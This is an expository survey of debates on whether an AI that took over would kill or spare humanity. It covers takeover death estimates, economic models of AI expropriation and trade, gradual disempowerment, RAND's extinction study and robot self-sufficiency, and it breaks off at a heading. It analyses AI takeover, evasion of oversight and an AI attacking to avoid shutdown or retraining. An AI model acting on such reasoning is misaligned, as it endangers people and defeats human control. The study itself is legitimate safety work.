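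Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter most. The figures below are based on the assumptions that the three causes are independent, that an AI with no motive to spare people kills everyone by expanding, and that an AI whose motive fails kills many people but not all. The second assumption fits Greenblatt's numbers, since he gives a 15% chance that the AI has no such motive and also a 15% chance of extinction through expansion.

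| Change to the estimate | Extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of a small motive falls from 85% to 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Chance of a small motive falls from 85% to 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
| Chance that a small motive fails doubles | 22% | 57% |
| The takeover itself kills 50% of people on average, up from 25% | 22% | 67% |
| Chance that the AI actively wants to harm people doubles | 26% | 54% |

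The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AI has any motive to spare people. The expected number of deaths also depends heavily on how violent the takeover is, because an AI could kill billions of people while fighting for control and then look after the survivors.

None of these inputs was measured, and Greenblatt's views have changed. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that everyone would die, so a takeover would have about a 33% chance of causing extinction. He later lowered the 50% estimate to perhaps 20%. He thinks disagreements of this size shouldn't greatly affect what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived.

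### Soares and Christiano

Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. It could harvest both them and the Sun, and if it took the Sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built a second superintelligence that might compete with it.

Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain survive mostly because some people like them. Similarly, an AI that enjoyed having humans around would keep them, but Soares believes that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

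The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the probability was closer to 50% than 99%. He thought Soares had ignored how little the AI would gain by killing people, which he put at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If AIs have similarly messy preferences, those might well include a slight concern for the civilisation that created them.

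Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs that need to expand quickly or seize resources from people. He also worries about weak AIs that kill people to take over, and about AIs with specific preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

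Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace people with an improved imitation. He also said that his essay was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and that he wasn't claiming high confidence that humanity would be denied even a small future in an alien zoo.

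That concession brings their positions much closer together. Soares's argument about indifference is convincing, but it needs a further argument that AIs will be indifferent before it can show that a takeover would likely kill people. Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, pointed out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that they will almost certainly die would mislead them if it isn't true. Shulman also doubted that an AI would need to kill people to stop them from building a rival, because it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using resources that would not be large compared with those needed to keep that person alive.

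Soares denied misleading people. He said almost all the plausible futures he could see for humanity involved something he would call death, even if an AI or alien later restored some people from stored copies of their brains.

### Caring about people in the right way

In another discussion with Soares, Christiano argued that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, care slightly about weaker creatures. He said it would be surprising if AIs were a million times less kind, particularly since they learn from human writing and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about someone's preferences, and most would turn out badly for that person. But the discussion moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to warp existing people rather than kill them.

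*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time doesn't necessarily have 95% of the right values. An AI's preferences would also affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to alter people.

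An AI that sincerely wanted to give people what they want could still go wrong. It might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might force people to live by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

These examples are better evidence that the future would not be good than that humans would go extinct. People forced to live by the values of the 2020s would still be alive. The possibility that an AI would edit people challenges Greenblatt more directly, because he would count a drastic enough change as death. Christiano answers that someone trying to help people will usually try something else if those people hate the result. He thinks an AI could do this without working out what humanity would want after ideal reflection.

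Yudkowsky and Soares remain much more pessimistic. In "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes agreed that a slight concern for people could save them, but put the chance of an AI having a reason to care at no more than 10–15%. The commenter gave about 1% to AIs learning such a concern in training, arguing that developers who could teach an AI to care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing only Greenblatt's figure for the chance that an AI has a reason to care with the midpoint of the 10–15% range gives the 89% chance of extinction in the table, which is close to Yudkowsky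 and Soares's view.

The reader gave most of the remaining probability to trade with aliens. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations might keep people alive, or store copies of them, in case those civilisations would trade for them. A more unusual idea is that a distant civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered their creators, and reward the ones that show mercy. A real AI might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends ideas of this kind and traces them to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. Perhaps 60% of Greenblatt's confidence that an AI would have some motive to spare people comes from trade, and 40% from the AI caring about people for its own reasons. Anyone who finds trade with aliens far-fetched should therefore probably put the chance of a small motive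 well below 85%.

### Would some people survive?

John Clark Levin agrees with much of Greenblatt's approach but expects the outcome to be more extreme. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

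Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were going to boil as an AI's factories expanded. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also expects human defences to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals can keep deaths in a pandemic low until they have more patients than they can treat, after which deaths may rise more than tenfold. An army can likewise protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

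He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that about half the passengers survive. But an AI, unlike a crash, could stop killing once people no longer posed a threat. Levin replies in part that AIs might not be so rational. He argues that current AI systems are often in a confused or malicious state when they defy people, and that a superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests.

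The argument that an AI would kill people because they might resist is most convincing if people discover its plans while they still have the means to fight. If the AI has taken control of the armies and power stations without much violence, people may be unable to resist enough to give it a reason to exterminate them. Their survival would then depend on whether it cared enough to protect them from its own industry.

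## Economic models of theft, taxation and trade by a stronger AI

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it profited from their work. Economists have long studied how rulers and bandits treat people who are too weak to resist them. Thompson applies this research to four situations in his paperclip example, in which a superintelligence needs zinc that people own.

### People can punish theft

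In the mildest case, people can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it, so it will buy if it expects punishment.

The AI should expect punishment only if punishing it would cost people less than the theft does. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth $10 million. If people can recover it and punish the AI at a cost of $4 million, they will, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc instead of stealing it. If doing so would cost $15 million, people are better off accepting the loss, so the AI steals. Thompson concludes that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AI, just as they tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

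An AI could exploit this by committing thousands of thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing. People could punish some of these thefts at a loss to deter the rest. But a superintelligence might be too strong for anyone to punish, as it is in Thompson's other cases.

### People can flee to a rival AI

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People can't punish any of them, but they can leave. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back. The AI can avoid this by skimming, or taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

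Leaving for a rival AI protects people only if the rival would treat them better. Thompson assumes it would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. People would also have to leave behind anything they couldn't move, including mines and farmland. And if the AIs agreed among themselves to treat people equally badly, leaving would not help.

### One AI rules everyone

If a single AI rules and nobody can leave, it has a different reason to limit what it takes. People who expect to lose everything they make will produce little. The economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why a secure dictator may rob his subjects less than a passing bandit. The dictator has what Olson called an encompassing interest in their output, because he will take a share of it for years.

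Thompson's version compares two plans. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, T the yearly tax it could collect instead, and s the smaller amount it could take each year after ruining people. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience: a gain of 100 next year is worth 100δ to it today. The total value of each plan is then:

Taxing every year: T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ)

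Taking everything: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The same condition decides whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, with s as its income after people have fled.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

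Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and almost all of its existence lies in the future. But patience also depends on what the AI could do with the resources now. If its industry doubled every year, it would make sense to value next year's income at half of today's. That puts δ at 0.5, and the AI in the example would take everything. The risk of losing power has a similar effect. With a 40% chance of being overthrown each year, even an otherwise perfectly patient AI would have a δ of 0.6. The protection is therefore weakest when AI is growing very fast or still fighting for control.

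Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason than a patient one to take everything at once.

A patient AI might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate so that people felt safe enough to invest. Thompson similarly argues that an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this made them productive enough to repay the cost. People would survive in either case, but they would be disempowered and would live well only to the extent that this was profitable for the AI.

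### The AI has a single chance to take

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI can take from people only once, so it gains nothing by keeping them productive. This might happen if many AIs had insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson's answer to this case draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

If people expect an AI to take any surplus zinc, they will produce only enough for themselves, and the little they have won't be worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them or pay them in advance for zinc that they will produce later. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and it could gain 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if a gain at the time of delivery is worth at least 60% as much to it as the same gain now. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI will seize what little they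 have.

People wouldn't need to organise a strike to withhold their output, since nobody has a reason to produce a surplus that the AI will steal. But withholding output protects only future production. The AI could still take existing mines, houses and machinery, or force people to work. Any payment for work would also have to be something the AI couldn't easily take back, such as a meal or a medical treatment.

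### If the AI can replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But his argument also works only if people produce something that the AI couldn't get more cheaply without them. This is why the AI's income in the taxation example falls to 10 after it takes everything.

Suppose instead that the AI replaces people with its own machines and earns 60 a year from their land and energy. Thompson doesn't model this case, and the numbers are again only an illustration. Taking everything gives the AI 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, while taxing gives it 40 a year, so the AI gets more by taking everything, however patient it is.

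Smaller values of R show how the protection disappears. S is still 100 and T is still 40.

| Yearly income after replacing people (R) | Patience (δ) needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | Taxing never pays |

Replacing people might be expensive at first, which would delay the danger but not remove it. If the machines cost 80 to build, the AI would gain only 20 in the first year but 60 a year after that. With these numbers, it would take everything if δ were above 0.5. Unlike in Thompson's model, where patience protects people, a patient AI would get rid of them here because it is willing to wait for its investment to pay off.

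*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives the same test in general terms. At first glance, an AI with the power to take someone's property would do so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He suggests that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its industry harmed people, they might be able to pay it to do less damage. But an AI that needed no human labour might still want the land, metal and sunlight that people own, and people could pay it only with something it wanted and couldn't take.

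### Why comparative advantage might not be enough

Thompson argues from comparative advantage that an AI would value human labour even if it could do every job better itself. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, as long as their relative abilities differ. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, faster than Betty, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its servers because its computing power was more valuable elsewhere.

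Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI could do an hour of someone's work using $2 of computer time. It would never pay that person more than $2 an hour, or $4,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. If the land and energy needed to keep the person alive could earn the AI $10,000 a year in some other use, the person couldn't afford to rent them. An AI able to take the land and energy by force would gain $10,000 a year and lose labour worth at most $4,000.

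Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and they think the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy too. If it is short of computer chips, it can save chips by hiring people, who don't need them to live. In that case trade could continue however intelligent the AI became.

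But making chips takes energy, land and metal. An AI short of chips would want to build more factories and power stations, so it would start competing with people for resources they need. A shortage of chips might protect people for years, but it is hard to see why it would protect them permanently.

### Would people be able to pay for sunlight?

Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give strangers $77 just because he can afford to. He meant this partly as an argument against the hope that people could trade with a superintelligence, which he likens to planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if the Oreo were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for far less. Similarly, people could trade for the Earth's sunlight only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the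 same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could make such a thing.

People might not need to earn much to stay alive, but their labour might be worth even less to a superintelligence. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more, because crops capture so little of the light that falls on them. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars became common. The usual calculation of gains from trade rests on the assumption that every worker stays alive, but a horse's work can be worth less than the hay it needs to live.

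He also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get, and he expects companies to make sure of this. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected that none of this shows that an AI would rob people, because theft is only sometimes more profitable than trade. He argued that an AI that attacked people would have to fight them and break whatever laws were in force, and would make other AIs afraid of it. In return it would gain raw materials that it could easily find elsewhere. The United States could occupy Costa Rica without much difficulty, but it doesn't, because it would gain so little.

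Other commenters replied that a superintelligence with sufficiently advanced technology could kill everyone before they noticed, with almost no loss to itself. Barnett answered that even a tiny loss would make this not worthwhile if the gain was smaller still. His logic is right, but the gain might not be so small. The AI would gain the use of the Earth and perhaps a slightly earlier start on colonising other star systems. Both sides are comparing a loss and a gain that nobody can measure, and which is larger could easily differ from one AI to another.

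### Would AIs protect property for their own sake?

Barnett's stronger argument is that AIs would want property rights to be secure because they would own property themselves. Most societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, although the elderly could do little to stop it. One reason is that younger people expect to be old one day. Similarly, newer models will make AIs obsolete, so they might not want to live in a world where the strong rob the weak.

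In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots obey the law. He compared a future run by machines to a foreign country where someone might retire. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much mind what the locals believe, but needs them to respect property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they did among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* added that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above what people need to survive, so modest savings today could support many descendants if their property remained secure.

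Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He asks why the other 49 American states don't change the law and take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, when they could easily win a war against it. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the whole economy would suffer. An AI that helped to rob people would similarly have to worry that it might be next. Unlike comparative advantage, this deterrent would protect people even if their labour was worth nothing.

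Assadi identifies several situations in which it would fail. A single AI that was stronger than everyone else combined would have nobody to fear. A group of AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He considers both unlikely. He puts the chance that AI will rapidly improve itself using only the computers it already has at 5–10%, and he doubts that AIs will be able to trust one another completely, because an AI's future behaviour is hard to predict even from its code. Judging from past conquests, he thinks people would be in most danger if a much stronger society of AIs appeared suddenly.

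AIs might also agree that only AIs can own property. Assadi thinks they would have little reason to divide the world into AIs and humans, particularly if the two had worked together for years. But societies have often denied property rights to one group without making everyone else fear for their own property. In England before 1870, for example, a woman's money and movable goods generally became her husband's when she married. A rule against human ownership could be just as stable if AIs were confident that it would never be extended to them.

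AIs' fear of being expropriated next is therefore most likely to protect people in a world where many AIs, none of them dominant, own property under the same laws as people and regularly become obsolete. It offers little protection against the single dominant superintelligence that Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Legal rights for AIs

Under current law, AIs own nothing, and those that make purchases spend somebody else's money. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict more likely. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI expects this even if it stays peaceful, so it has nothing to lose by attacking.

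They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to attacking each other. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A law against switching AIs off might not help much, because anything AIs gained from it would be a loss to people, who would be tempted to repeal it. A peace treaty wouldn't be reliable either, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

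Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computer time. In their model, each side gains only 3 from each trade, but they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but if the two sides are impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), where δ now measures patience from one trade to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If they trade once a day, each side must value a gain a year from now at least 80% as much as the same gain today, which seems achievable.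 If they trade once a year, the figure is 99.94%. Peace therefore depends on trade being frequent or very valuable.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that peace is especially likely to fail between people and AIs, partly because it is hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works. Two sides that disagree about who would win will struggle to agree on terms. And if AIs are becoming stronger every year, people may be tempted to attack while they still can. For these reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, or the right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities.

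They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups had roughly similar abilities, and neither could replace the other with machines.

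The proposal could also backfire, because an AI free to earn money might spend years growing rich legally and attack once it no longer needed human customers. Salib and Goldstein think their proposal would still do more good than harm, partly because people could deter an AI that owned property by threatening to fine it. That seems plausible for AIs of roughly human ability, but with a superintelligence the proposal has the same problem as Thompson's model, since it works only while people have something to sell. Assadi's similar proposal doesn't depend on human labour, but it does require AIs to fear one another.

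### Losing economic power without theft

People could also lose control of the economy without theft. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. If AI does more and more of the work, that dependence disappears. People could lose control in this way even if AI improved only gradually.

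The process starts when people lose their wages. About 60% of America's national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, companies that keep human staff will lose out to those that don't. Workers will lose the power to strike, and income will go to whoever owns the AI, though in some cases AI systems might effectively own themselves.

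Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if the economy grew a hundredfold while their share of spending fell from 100% to 2%, they could spend twice as much as before but would have little influence over what the economy produced. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could happen even if every human owner's property rights remained intact, because land and energy prices could rise faster than even quickly growing savings. That possibility is a problem for Hanson's comparison with retirement.

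Votes might not help as much as people expect. Governments have had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and work in offices. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and it could use AI to influence what they believed. Elections might continue, but politicians would face growing pressure from the companies that paid most of the taxes.

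Countries that live on oil money offer a partial test. Many are dictatorships, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one and shared its oil wealth widely. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in the government's dependence on taxpayers. The test is only partial because even Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

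Culture changes for similar reasons. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers' communities tended to die out with them. AI can write, recommend and discuss ideas without people. It could test enormous numbers of ideas to find the most addictive or divisive, and spread those faster than societies could learn to resist them. As people came to rely on AI for news, advice and friendship, they would have less influence over their own culture.

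Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, people might vote for limits on AI to protect their jobs, but AI companies would have more money each year to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't solve the problem. A perfectly obedient AI might advise a company to dismiss its staff because its competitors were about to do the same, and every company could receive the same good advice.

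Wages might not collapse, however. Salib and Goldstein point out that when machines make some goods much cheaper, people often spend a larger share of their income on whatever still requires human labour. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. If people continue to prefer human teachers, carers or musicians, spending on them could grow. But there would have to be enough work that people want other people to do, and customers would need an income, which they might not have if the rest of the economy no longer employed them.

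*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection matters more for a slow process than for a sudden takeover, because over several decades a war, a financial crisis or a popular revolt might halt AI development or change who benefits from it. But the interruption would have to come before AI can replace most workers cheaply. After that, competition could push people out of the economy even if AI stopped improving.

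## Studies of whether an AI could physically destroy humanity

Arguments about whether an AI would kill everyone mostly take for granted that it could. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of this assumption, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, not whether it would want to. They did not count a disaster that killed billions of people and ended civilisation as extinction if enough survivors remained to rebuild the population.

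In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that he and his colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out, for nuclear war, disease and climate change, what an AI would have to do to kill every human and what obstacles it would face.

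The hypothesis would remain unproven however many scenarios failed, though a single convincing one would refute it. The study covers three known dangers, and a superintelligence might invent another that it doesn't cover.

### Nuclear war, disease and climate change

The world has just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. To kill all 8.2 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000. Covering all the land would be even harder. Excluding Antarctica, there are about 11,000 square kilometres of land per warhead, the area of a circle with a radius of about 60 km, which is far more than any warhead can destroy.

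Smoke and fallout could kill far more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. But Vermeer reports that even the smokiest possible war would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The comparison with the dinosaurs limits how bad the damage could be, but doesn't show that people would survive it. However, people can store food and move to wherever crops still grow. The RAND team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI somehow launched every warhead.

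A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. A disease would have to kill all but one person in two million to leave only 4,000 survivors.

These figures assume that the disease reaches everyone. If 1% of people avoided infection, 82 million would survive even if the disease killed everybody who caught it. The RAND team thought a pandemic could probably be engineered to spread around the world and kill nearly everyone it infected, so the main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off. An AI would have to find these people and kill them in some other way while the workers who ran its power stations were dead or dying. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither establish that extinction by disease was likely nor rule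 it out. Other researchers have run separate trials to test whether current AI helps people with the laboratory work.

Even if enough people survived to repopulate the Earth, they might not manage to do so. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 100 in a city of a million, with no working hospitals and little idea of who else was alive. The RAND researchers acknowledge that such a population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. They also note that an AI could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

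Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer argues that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The Sociable reports that the RAND team considered this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what part an AI would play. Releasing enough gas would require manufacturing it on a huge scale and hiding the factories and their purpose from international monitors.

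### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, since none of these scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and keep its actions hidden for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

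Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. But the four aren't independent. An AI that was very good at deceiving people could more easily gain control of physical systems, for example by persuading a company to let it run them.

No current AI has all four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems before it could cause humanity to lose control. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

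He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance. These measures would make extinction less likely whether or not an AI caused it, but they would do much less to stop an AI from taking power by other means.

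### An AI already in control could take its time

Critics replied that the study is about an AI attacking a civilisation that can still defend itself. They argued that an AI that had already taken over wouldn't need to kill everyone in one attack. It could do so over centuries, using methods that wouldn't work against people who could resist, such as cutting off food if it controlled the supply.

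Most of RAND's requirements matter much less in that case, because an AI in control already has the physical systems and no longer needs to hide. It might cause extinction without aiming to, since its growing industry could overheat the planet, as Greenblatt warns. RAND's conclusion that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies to the attacks it studied, not to centuries of industrial growth that nobody can stop. The fourth requirement still applies, because an AI that relied on human workers would shut itself down by killing them all.

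The critics assume the AI has already taken over and don't show how it could. But they point out that taking over usually requires far fewer deaths than extinction. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Dutch army was already losing, and this figure excludes deaths in the fighting, but total deaths were still well under 1% of the population.

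### What it would take for AI to survive alone

AI depends on people to make its chips, repair the buildings that house them and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. The RAND report argues that if enough people died in a pandemic, this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down".

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what an AI would need to escape this problem. Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster at METR, which evaluates AI systems. She defines AI as self-sufficient if the AIs and the machines they controlled could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

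Just to keep the existing computers running, robots would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out pumps and deal with storms and fires. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new data centres and power stations. At first they might manage without new hardware by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually.

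Self-sufficiency depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. An AI might know how to run every power station in a country, but if people still did the work, no robots would be in place to take over when they died. Cotra thinks the delay between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it would be short. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back by more than a couple of years.

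In 2026 Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She predicts that self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

### Hands, repairs and the last 1% of the work

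Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is that the robots aren't intelligent enough. If she's right, better software could quickly make existing designs far more capable. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and no robot hand is as good. Robots can dance well, he says, because the physics of large movements is simpler than the physics of handling objects.

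Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, has run into both problems. In September it was making several hundred a week, but their hands broke and their AI coped badly with unfamiliar tasks, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Musk also said Tesla had to make sure the robots didn't wear out after a month of use.

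The faster robots wear out, the more replacements a society that depends on them has to build. Suppose AI needed 30 million robots to run its mines, factories and power stations. It would have to build 3 million replacements a year if each robot lasted ten years, but 360 million a year if each lasted a month. Human bodies heal by themselves and can work for decades, and Lee doubts that engineers know how to build anything comparable from steel and plastic.

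Lee also argues that the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. He thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to install a fixed, specialised robot and pay a person to bring it parts than to buy a humanoid robot that does both. Companies could then automate 99% of the work and still need people. In his example, if one task at a mine in Chile requires a human, someone has to be in Chile to do it. Because there are tasks like this all over the world, he thinks AI would need far more than a few thousand people.

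He also compares robots with earlier machines that took longer to spread than their early performance suggested. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots bring lunch to students at an American university. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly for years before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver.

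These cases show that people adopt machines slowly when profits are small and safety rules are strict. They are less informative about a superintelligence trying to become independent, since it might build robots at a loss and ignore safety rules. An AI could also get by with clumsier robots than people would buy. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

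### Chip factories and knowledge that nobody wrote down

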